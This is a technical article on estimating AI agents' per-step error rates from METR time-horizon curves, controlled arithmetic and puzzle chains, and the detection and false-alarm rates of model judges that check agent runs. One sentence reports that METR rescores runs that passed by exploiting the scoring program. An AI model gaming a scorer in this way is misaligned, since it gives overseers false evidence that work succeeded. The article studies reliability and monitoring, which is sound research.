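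Most of the published analysis is based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January. The tasks take humans from seconds to about 30 hours. On this suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the March note. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Strong models fail too few of the tasks for the data to determine the upper part of the curve.

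METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

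### From a horizon to an error rate per step

The simplest way to get an error rate from these curves is to suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for METR's data (Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). If the hazard is a constant λ per human minute, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). This chance is one half at t = T50, so λ = ln 2/T50, and the success curve is

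S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T50 is the agent's half-life under this model. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day-long task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times T50, the 90% horizon about a seventh of T50 and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

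Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 human minutes, and each of its steps does half a minute of human work. The hazard is ln 2/120, or 0.58% per human minute, and a two-hour task takes 240 steps. The error rate per step is

ε = 1 − 2^(−0.5/120) ≈ 0.29%

With a check cost of c = 4, the placement formula would then put a check after about every 35 steps. The same conversion gives these rates for METR's published horizons:

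| Model | 50% horizon in human hours (95% interval) | Implied ε per half human minute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) | 0.58% (0.33–1.08%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) | 0.34% (0.20–0.60%) |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 0.16% (0.07–0.30%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 0.11% (0.05–0.20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (5.3–66) | 0.05% (0.01–0.11%) |

The first four horizons predate a correction to METR's fitting method that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would correspond to an ε of 0.014%.

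Converting T50 to a hazard per minute assumes that the hazard is constant throughout each task and the same for all tasks. Converting that to a hazard per step assumes that every step corresponds to the same amount of human work. Treating the result as ε assumes that every mistake makes the run fail and that every failure starts with a mistake.

Users can avoid the assumption about minutes by counting the steps in an agent's logs. METR observes that agents take fewer actions than people because they often write at once what a person would write in several rounds. If an agent takes about 80 steps over a two-hour task instead of 240, the same 50% success rate implies an ε of 1 − 0.5^(1/80), or 0.86%, which is three times the first estimate even though the agent is the same. The step count should come from successful runs, since failed ones may stop early or repeat the same actions.

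### Evidence that the hazard falls

Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k = 1, rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord put most of the values near 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by a factor of 2.5 each time the length grows tenfold. Adding a parameter never worsens a curve's best fit, so Ord gave more weight to the agreement between models than to the fit. If the true hazard were constant, the estimates should have fallen on both sides of 1.

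For people attempting the same tasks, k is about 0.37. Ord's earlier paper noted that human success drops off more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Two possible reasons are that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes and that the human data combine people of different ability.

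METR's own curve implies a falling hazard too whenever its slope is below 0.69 per doubling (β below 1). The curves all pass through 50% at T50, and they separate as the tasks get shorter or longer:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, 0.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T50/100 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| T50/10 | 93.3% | 87.1% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
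| 2 × T50 | 25.0% | 32.4% | 35.0% | 35.4% |
| 10 × T50 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.0% |

For tasks a tenth as long as T50, the constant hazard implies that 6.7% of attempts fail. The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.7 imply 12% to 13%, about twice the constant-hazard rate. An ε computed from T50 is therefore too low for short tasks, and it is too high for very long ones.

The choice of curve matters for checks because a segment between two checks is usually much shorter than T50. For an agent with a 12-hour T50 and a check every ten steps (five minutes of human work), the constant hazard gives a failure rate of 0.5% per segment, the logistic curve 1.3% and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 about 3.5%. The highest rate is seven times the lowest, although all three curves have the same T50.

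The data are not enough to determine which curve is right at these lengths. In METR's tests on left-out task families, the Weibull curve predicted about as well as the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data, and reports that its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. For the curves in the table, it is about a sixth as long, so the size of the gap depends on the fitted slopes.

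Measuring error rates on short tasks directly would require a different benchmark. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would be expected to fail only three of 300 tasks. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, their estimated 99% horizons would all be zero.

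Occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the current fits, changing the estimated hazard on tasks of several hours. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 after changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Because of this distortion, METR also tried a curve capped at 99.5% success, which leaves some risk of failure on even the shortest tasks.

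### Different tasks or a changing hazard?

A falling success curve is not the history of a typical run, because METR does not observe runs partway through. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and the five-minute tasks are complete jobs with their own instructions, not the first five minutes of longer ones. If the curve did describe a typical run, then with k = 0.6 an agent would fail 16% of the time in the first tenth of T50 but only 4% of the time in the last tenth before T50, and a user would check often at the start and seldom later.

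A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 human hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Task length (human minutes) | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 79.4% | 89.5% | 2.1% |
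| 15 | 98.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 95.8% | 6.3% | 51.0% | 0.35% |
| 240 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.07% |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of about 30 from the first row to the last. At short lengths, the hard tasks cause almost all the failures. At one hour, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making the tasks longer adds failures only on the easy ones. The overall 50% horizon is 66 minutes, and success at a tenth of that length is 87%, which matches the Weibull curve with k = 0.7.

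Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. More data of the same kind would not rule it out, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 equals some mixture of constant hazards, and so does METR's logistic curve with β below 1. Success rates by task length therefore cannot show whether agents become more reliable during a run.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks at an agent's 50% horizon were equally hard, the agent would get the same result in six out of six attempts on only about 3% of them.

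In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks and found the same pattern. A curve based only on task length, assuming independent attempts, predicted that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would all succeed or all fail, but 83% did. Tasks of the same length clearly differ a great deal in difficulty for a given model, so a mixture of difficulties explains at least part of the falling hazard.

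The hazard may also change within a run, but the TRAVERSE labels don't support a general decline. First mistakes came early in computer-use tasks and rather late in software tasks.

Even if an operator cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones, it matters which explanation is right once a check fails. If the agent passes one check after another, the task is probably easy, and the expected hazard falls as the overall curve implies. In the example above, with a perfect check after 15 human minutes of work, the first segment fails 25.5% of the time. If all tasks were alike, a second attempt at that segment would also fail 25.5% of the time. In the mixture, a task whose first segment failed has a 98% probability of being hard, so the second attempt fails 49% of the time. If the first segment passes, the next one fails 18% of the time.

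The placement formula is therefore too optimistic when tasks vary in difficulty, because it assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the extreme case, the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, retrying from the last accepted state would probably waste money. Users can test for this in their own logs by comparing segments' failure rates on first and second attempts. A higher rate on the second is a sign of mixed difficulty.

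Repeated attempts are less useful for estimating the error rate on a particular task. Even six successes in six attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 39%. A better estimate combines many tasks and lets each have its own success rate. Nguyen and Fithian do this with item-response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together.

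### Noise and uneven difficulty on the time axis

Errors in the human times can also make the hazard appear to fall. If METR records a three-hour task as taking one hour, agents will fail it more often than a true one-hour task. Errors like this add failures at the short end of the curve, and errors in the other direction add successes at the long end, so the curve flattens. The errors are large. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

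To estimate the effect of noise in the recorded times, METR added more noise, refitted the curves and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 to 76 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to 6, while a constant hazard predicts 3.1. Noise in the task lengths may therefore explain a good part of the departure from Ord's first model, although METR warns that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

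Task difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's fit with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Their two statistical models predicted results on left-out task families better than a single-slope version of METR's fit on all 12 of their measures, mostly because they were more accurate for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

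On the flexible curve, an agent succeeds about as often on 30-minute tasks as on two-minute tasks, probably because METR's tasks of those two lengths happen to be about equally hard for AI. If this flat stretch reflected the hazard within a task, agents would hardly ever fail between the second and the thirtieth minute and would then start failing again. Many segments between checks would also be two to 30 minutes long, and dividing the failure rate by the number of minutes would give an error rate about 15 times higher for two-minute tasks than for 30-minute ones.

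METR's human times don't match every user's. The people it times usually know nothing about the project in advance, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the code might be much faster. If a regular employee needs 40 minutes for a job that takes the people METR times two hours, entering 40 minutes in the formula overestimates the chance of success. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, differing by a factor of 40 to 100 between software and visual computer use.

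Even if its length is correct, a short task may be a poor substitute for a segment of a long one. Midway through a long run, the agent already knows the files and the goal, which can make the next five minutes easier. But it also depends on everything it has done so far and has a longer record to keep track of. METR excludes long tasks that consist of separate pieces, such as 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems. Those would fit the constant hazard assumption best, because the probability of completing the whole task would be the product of the probabilities of completing its parts.

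### Failures and mistakes

A success curve doesn't count the mistakes that an agent recovers from. If agents recover from 72% of their mistakes, as they did in the labelled software runs, a failure rate of 0.29% per step corresponds to an ε of about 1.0%, assuming every failure starts with a mistake.

That condition does not hold either. Both kinds of estimate can be compared on the same agents using the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled. In software, the failure rate was about 25% over 30 steps, so a constant hazard would be 1 − 0.75^(1/30), or about 1.0% per step. In computer use, a failure rate of 63% over 31 steps gives 3.2% per step.

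| Estimate per step | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard from the failure rate | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| First mistakes per step at risk, from step labels | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| First mistakes, with a hidden one in every diffuse failure | 2.3% | 3.9% |

In software, the failure rate underestimates ε because agents recover from some errors, but in computer use, diffuse failures push it above the estimate from step labels. An estimate based on success rates is therefore not a lower bound on ε, and no fixed correction would work in both domains. Such an estimate is closer to the rate that matters when the only check is a test of the finished task, since that test also catches diffuse failures.

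Some failures are not caused by mistakes in the work. METR stops an agent that exceeds its token or time limit and counts the run as a failure, even if the agent was on the right track. Before publishing, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. Its reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program and change their scores where necessary. Anyone estimating ε from a company's own success rates would have to make similar corrections.

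### Few tasks at the long end

*How to game the METR plot* criticises the small number of tasks behind the headline figures. In 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could have raised its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on the trend over the previous six years and on similar trends in other data sets.

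METR concedes much of the criticism. In its January note, a researcher who also worked on the original paper admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher argues that the long-run trend is the main result, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude and so show the rate of progress even if each one is imprecise. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

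A few tasks can still change a result considerably. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a small number of tasks.

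*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) defends the trend convincingly, but the defence does not help someone who needs an error rate for one model. The analysis included the uncertainty in the human times at every stage, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% once the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and, under a constant hazard, would change ε by the same factor.

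For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours means ε could vary twelvefold. At half a minute of human time per step and c = 4, the best spacing between checks could be anywhere from 59 to 212 steps, even if the hazard were constant and every failure came from a mistake.

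## Error rates measured on tasks with known answers

An experimenter can't tell from success rates whether an agent's error rate changes during a run or some tasks are harder for it. They can distinguish the two on a task where a program grades every step, such as a long chain of arithmetic. Each extra label then requires only a model call, and they can start the agent from the same correct state many times.

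The experimenter first measures error rates on one set of chains and uses them to forecast success and cost on other chains. The experimenter then runs the agent on those chains without changing the forecast. If the results match the forecast, they support both the estimate of ε and the placement model, because the forecast depends on both.

### A forecast for GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in this way at its medium reasoning setting. At each of the 16 steps in a chain, the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add a second constant and keep the last 16 digits. Each step after the first started from the previous result, so one wrong digit made the rest of the chain wrong.

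On the calibration chains, the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. It also checked single steps by answering yes or no. A check used 0.874 times as many tokens as a step, so c = 0.874.

If the error rate per step, ε, is constant at 0.049, a 16-step chain should be correct with probability 0.951^16, or 44.8%. The model solved 51 of 100 new chains. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 51 successes in 100 attempts is 41% to 61%, which includes the predicted 44.8%.

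A second test concerned the placement formula. A program checked the work after every k steps and sent the model back to the last accepted number if the result was wrong. The program made no mistakes, and the researchers chose to count each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps.

| Quantity | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chains solved without any check | 44.8% | 51 of 100 |
| Error rate per step within chains | 4.89% | 4.89% |
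| Attempts per segment, k = 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| Attempts per segment, k = 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| Attempts per segment, k = 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |
| Cost per chain, k = 4, check price 1 | 24.4 | 24.2 (22.3–26.3) |

At each price, the interval with the lowest forecast cost also had the lowest measured cost: 4 steps at a price of 1, 8 at a price of 4, and 16 at a price of 16. The agreement at the highest price is weak evidence for the formula, which gives almost the same cost for 8 steps (71.7) as for 16 (71.4).

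The third test compared five policies: running without checks, voting among repeated answers, checking each step, checking segments with rollback, and combining the last two. The researchers wanted a failure rate of at most 10% and fixed their selection rule before seeing the new chains. The rule chose rollback with a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy required the least work of any certified to meet the target. It failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain (95% interval 24.1 to 26.4), exactly as forecast. Without checks, each chain would have taken 16 steps and failed about half the time.

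The result depends on a segment check that uses a shortcut few real tasks have. Four "multiply and add" steps are equivalent to a single one with different constants. A program worked out those constants outside the part of the experiment where costs were counted, so checking four steps was no harder than checking one.

The contest also involved factors that the simple formula leaves out. For a perfect check at a price of 0.874, the formula gives a cost of 23.8 and no failures. The higher forecast and the one failure suggest that the check gave some wrong verdicts or that the policy limited the number of retries.

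### Hard states and bad luck

The share of wrong answers among repeated samples from the same point in a chain varied sharply between points. A single error rate of 4.9% did not describe these samples, and a model with a separate rate for each state explained the failures on new chains much better.

The forecast of 44.8% could still be accurate because a single pass visits each state only once. Two agents could both err on 4.9% of steps even if one has the same error rate in every state and the other errs 49% of the time in one state out of ten, scattered at random, and never in the others.

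| | Same rate everywhere | One hard state in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Success over 16 steps in one pass | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Chance that a retry of a failed step also fails | 4.9% | 49% |
| Average attempts per step, perfect check after each step | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Average attempts per chain, perfect check after step 16 | 2.23 | 4.34 |

The two agents look different only when they have to retry. GPT-6 Astra needed 2.08 attempts per chain with one check at the end, so it probably varied much less than the second agent, at least on those chains.

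Repeated sampling measures the difference directly. Let ε be the average error rate over states and V the variance of the error rate between states. The chance that a second attempt fails at a step where the first attempt failed is

ε + V/ε

If V is zero, a failure doesn't change the probability that the next attempt from the same state will fail. V can be estimated by running the agent m times from each of many states and counting the wrong answers, w, at each one. The average of w(w−1)/(m(m−1)) over states estimates ε² + V. With two attempts per state, this average is the share of states where both attempts went wrong.

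More attempts per state can show which states are hard. If every state had an error rate of 4.9%, 50 attempts would produce two or three wrong answers on average, and only about one state in 7,000 would have ten or more. A state with ten wrong answers is therefore almost certainly hard. To estimate only the average error rate, it is better to spread the same number of calls over more states, because repeated attempts at one state give little information about the others.

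*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used this method on two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board, which takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models the solution method and the current position, asked for one move and the resulting position, and sampled 25 to 50 answers for each step.

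In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini did not exceed 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had error rates near zero, but a few exceeded 50%, for o4-mini from n = 12 and for the newer GPT-5.2 at n = 15. On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually dropped a piece when copying a long row of identical pieces, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The hard steps differed largely between models, so one model's hard steps don't reliably predict another's.

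Hard states do the most harm to methods that rely on agreement between samples. Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini answer each step repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. It solved Checkers Jumping in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. More votes do not help at a step where the most common answer is wrong. Retrying until a reliable check passes works better, because a step with a 60% error rate then takes only 2.5 attempts on average. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra apparently had no steps where the most common answer was wrong, since a vote among 15 answers got all 96 steps of six chains right.

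A step can also be hard only from a particular starting point. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in Checkers Jumping with n = 15 right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. If the same is true of other tasks, returning to an earlier state could succeed where repeated attempts from the latest one fail. The placement formula doesn't include this benefit.

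### Calibrating a run of a million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues wanted a model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They needed to estimate the error rate before paying for the full experiment. Each model call received the solution method, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. Because the correct position before every move is known, they could test a random sample of steps without playing through the game.

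They found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks, so it was reasonable to extrapolate from the sample to the full task. For the full run they chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that answers without extended reasoning, because its price and error rate gave it the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models.

The researchers used voting to correct errors. The system asks for new answers to the same step until one answer leads every other by k votes. If all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, and attempts are independent, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

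(1 + (ε/(1−ε))^k)^(−s)

At ε = 0.1%, a million steps without voting would almost certainly include an error. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The researchers aimed for at least 95%, so they chose three. By the formula, three is the smallest lead that meets this target for any ε between about 0.02% and 0.36%, so a rough estimate of ε was enough. The full run finished without an error.

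The calibration was less informative about hard states. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that its errors were nearly independent. But at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run contains only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of errors recurred on a second attempt on average, two such runs would show no repeats 5% to 6% of the time.

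The full run revealed exceptions, such as step 10,241, where the system needed 18 votes to reach a decision. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but many answers got the order of the disks wrong and moved disk 13 instead. The correct move eventually won the vote. A sample of 10,000 steps will usually miss a state that occurs once in a million steps, and even a type of state that occurs 300 times in a million has about a 5% chance of being missed. A calibration sample can therefore give an accurate average error rate but miss the steps most likely to ruin a very long run.

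Across the full run, the first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, at least when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. The error rate rose from about 0.1% to roughly 10% once an answer exceeded about 700 tokens. The researchers therefore discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or had formatting errors, which removed many of the repeated mistakes. Checking length took almost no extra computation, and it worked because a model that had gone wrong tended to keep writing.

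### Errors in the context

Arithmetic and puzzle experiments can give the model a fresh start at each step, but most agents keep a record of their earlier actions, including the wrong ones. In labelled runs, errors tend to follow errors, but those runs do not show whether the first error causes the next or both come from a difficult stretch of the task. On a task with known answers, an experimenter can test this by changing the record while keeping the task the same.

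Sinha and colleagues measured error rates on a running sum. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word and adds that word's number to the total. The first models they tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning at length. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so an error rate measured on the first turn would have been far too low for later turns.

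To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the record. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong.

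Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. For the other models, deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task does not depend on older information. Asking models to recheck their previous total was less reliable, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking.

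Later work shows that reasoning does not always protect models from errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts at the same problem in context. Performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect persisted even when the model was told that the attempt was wrong or correctly judged it wrong itself. The two results are compatible, because a wrong total from an earlier turn has little bearing on the next addition, while a failed solution gives the model an approach to follow.

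An error rate measured in a clean context also only partly predicts which problems a model will get wrong after a mistake. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context, using 50 attempts per problem. On spatial reasoning problems, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. Some problems that a model normally solves easily become difficult once its context contains errors.

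If a rollback restores the files but leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, a retry may be more likely to fail, even if the step is easy from the restored state. An experimenter can measure this effect by retrying the same failed steps with and without the old attempt in the conversation.

Newer models can also do more steps in one call. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, these lengths would correspond to error rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% per step. However, only the final sum was scored, so the models may have corrected mistakes along the way. When a model does thousands of steps inside a single call, no outside check can be made between them, so it is natural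 to measure ε per call.

### What the controlled tasks leave out

These error rates are of little use outside the tasks they were measured on. All of these experiments made the model do the work itself, while an ordinary agent would use a calculator for the arithmetic and write a short program for the Tower of Hanoi. The ε of 4.9% applies to GPT-6 Astra doing 16-digit arithmetic at one reasoning setting. Zhao and colleagues also gave the same model chains of 16 mathematics problems, each of which used the previous answer. With the full history in its context, the model got every problem right in 65 of 70 new chains. Its error rate was therefore about 0.5% per problem, roughly a tenth of the rate on the arithmetic chains.

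The controlled tasks also leave out some of the ways agents succeed and fail. In the arithmetic chains, every step has one right answer and a mistake is permanent, whereas an agent repairing a program may have several good next steps and can often recover from a bad one. Recovery was possible even in the mathematics chains, where two of the five flawed chains still ended with the right answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues treat the product of step success probabilities as only a baseline, because recovery raises the chance of success above that product and dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance. The chains also contain nothing like the diffuse failures in the labelled runs.

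Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on more realistic benchmarks and judged that agents had repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Wang, Wen and colleagues provide a firmer comparison from repeated runs of tool-using agents. With the model and task held constant, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard path if the previous call had done so. A departure is not always a mistake, but the result is consistent with the experiments on altered records.

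The experimental design is easier to transfer than the rates. A company whose agents work on code can save the files and the conversation before selected steps, run the agent ten times from each saved state, and grade the results with the project's tests. This would show how much the failure rate on the company's own tasks varies between states and whether retries work. The tests would have to be good enough to serve as the known answer. The method would not work for steps that send an email or place an order, because nobody can restore the state that existed before them.

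## Detection and false-alarm rates of verifiers

An experimenter can estimate a verifier's detection probability d and false-alarm rate f by running it on a labelled test set and measuring the fraction of wrong items it rejects, which gives d, and the fraction of right items it rejects, which gives f. Few studies publish both rates. Most give recall, precision and their combined score, F1, and readers can calculate f from these only if they know how many wrong and right items the test set contained.

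### From published scores to d and f

Recall is the same as d. To get f, suppose the test has W wrong items and R right ones. The verifier rejects dW wrong items, and precision is the share of all its rejections that these make up. The remaining rejections are false alarms, so

f = d × (W/R) × (1 − precision)/precision

Rahman and colleagues (September 2026) asked six language models to judge the runs in TRAVERSE. Each model read a complete run and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found no mistake. Any answer other than −1 counts as a rejection. The software runs come from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in public code repositories. Of these runs, 306 contain a mistake and 294 do not. On these runs, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 82.0% and a precision of 60.9%, so it rejected 412 runs, of which 251 were flawed. The other 161 had no mistake, so the false-alarm rate f is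 161/294, or 55%.

The same calculation for all six judges gives these rates. The computer-use runs come from Terminal-Bench, with 541 flawed runs and 180 clean ones.

| Judge | d, SWE-bench | f, SWE-bench | F1, SWE-bench | d, Terminal-Bench | f, Terminal-Bench | F1, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 70% | 98% | 79% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 43% | 92% | 51% | 88% |
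| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 65% | 97% | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 64% | 93% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 65% | 92% | 72% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 54% | 65% | 84% | 62% | 82% |
| Reject every run | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it excludes correct items that a verifier accepts. When most items are wrong, a verifier can score well by rejecting nearly everything. Three quarters of the Terminal-Bench runs contain a mistake, so rejecting every run would give an F1 of 86%, and the best judge scores about two points higher. On SWE-bench, five of the six judges score lower than they would by rejecting every run.

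Precision also changes with the base rate. If only 10% of software runs contained a mistake, GPT-5.5's precision would fall from 61% to 14%, with d and f unchanged.

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by (1−d)/(1−f), which is the useful number for deciding where to place checks. This factor is 0.11 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, so a run it accepts is much more likely to be sound than an unchecked one. But GPT-5.5 accepts only one sound run in five, so even an agent that never erred would need about five attempts to pass, if false alarms were independent. Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench accepts most sound runs, but its factor is 0.82, so a run it accepts is hardly safer than an unchecked one.

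The computer-use false-alarm rates may overstate how often the judges wrongly rejected runs. Among all the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, about half of those without an identifiable mistake still failed because of several weak decisions. If the 180 clean runs in the benchmark are a similar mixture, a careful judge might reasonably have rejected half of them. Even then, GPT-5.5 must have rejected at least 59% of the successful runs.

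Some studies report accuracy instead of d and f. *VeriCUA* (October 2026), which studies a verifier that actively gathers evidence, reports accuracy and balanced accuracy, the average of d and 1−f. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, the verifier had an accuracy of 86.3% and a balanced accuracy of 81.2%. These figures would imply d = 94% and f = 32% if 70% of the runs had failed, but d = 68% and f = 6% if 30% had failed. Balanced accuracy alone determines only the difference between d and f, which is 62 percentage points here.

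### Newer judges

Newer models are not clearly better at separating good runs from bad ones. In October 2026, Shen, Tang and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the TRAVERSE prompt and had them judge 47 failed and 10 successful runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench tasks (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026).

| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
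| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 |

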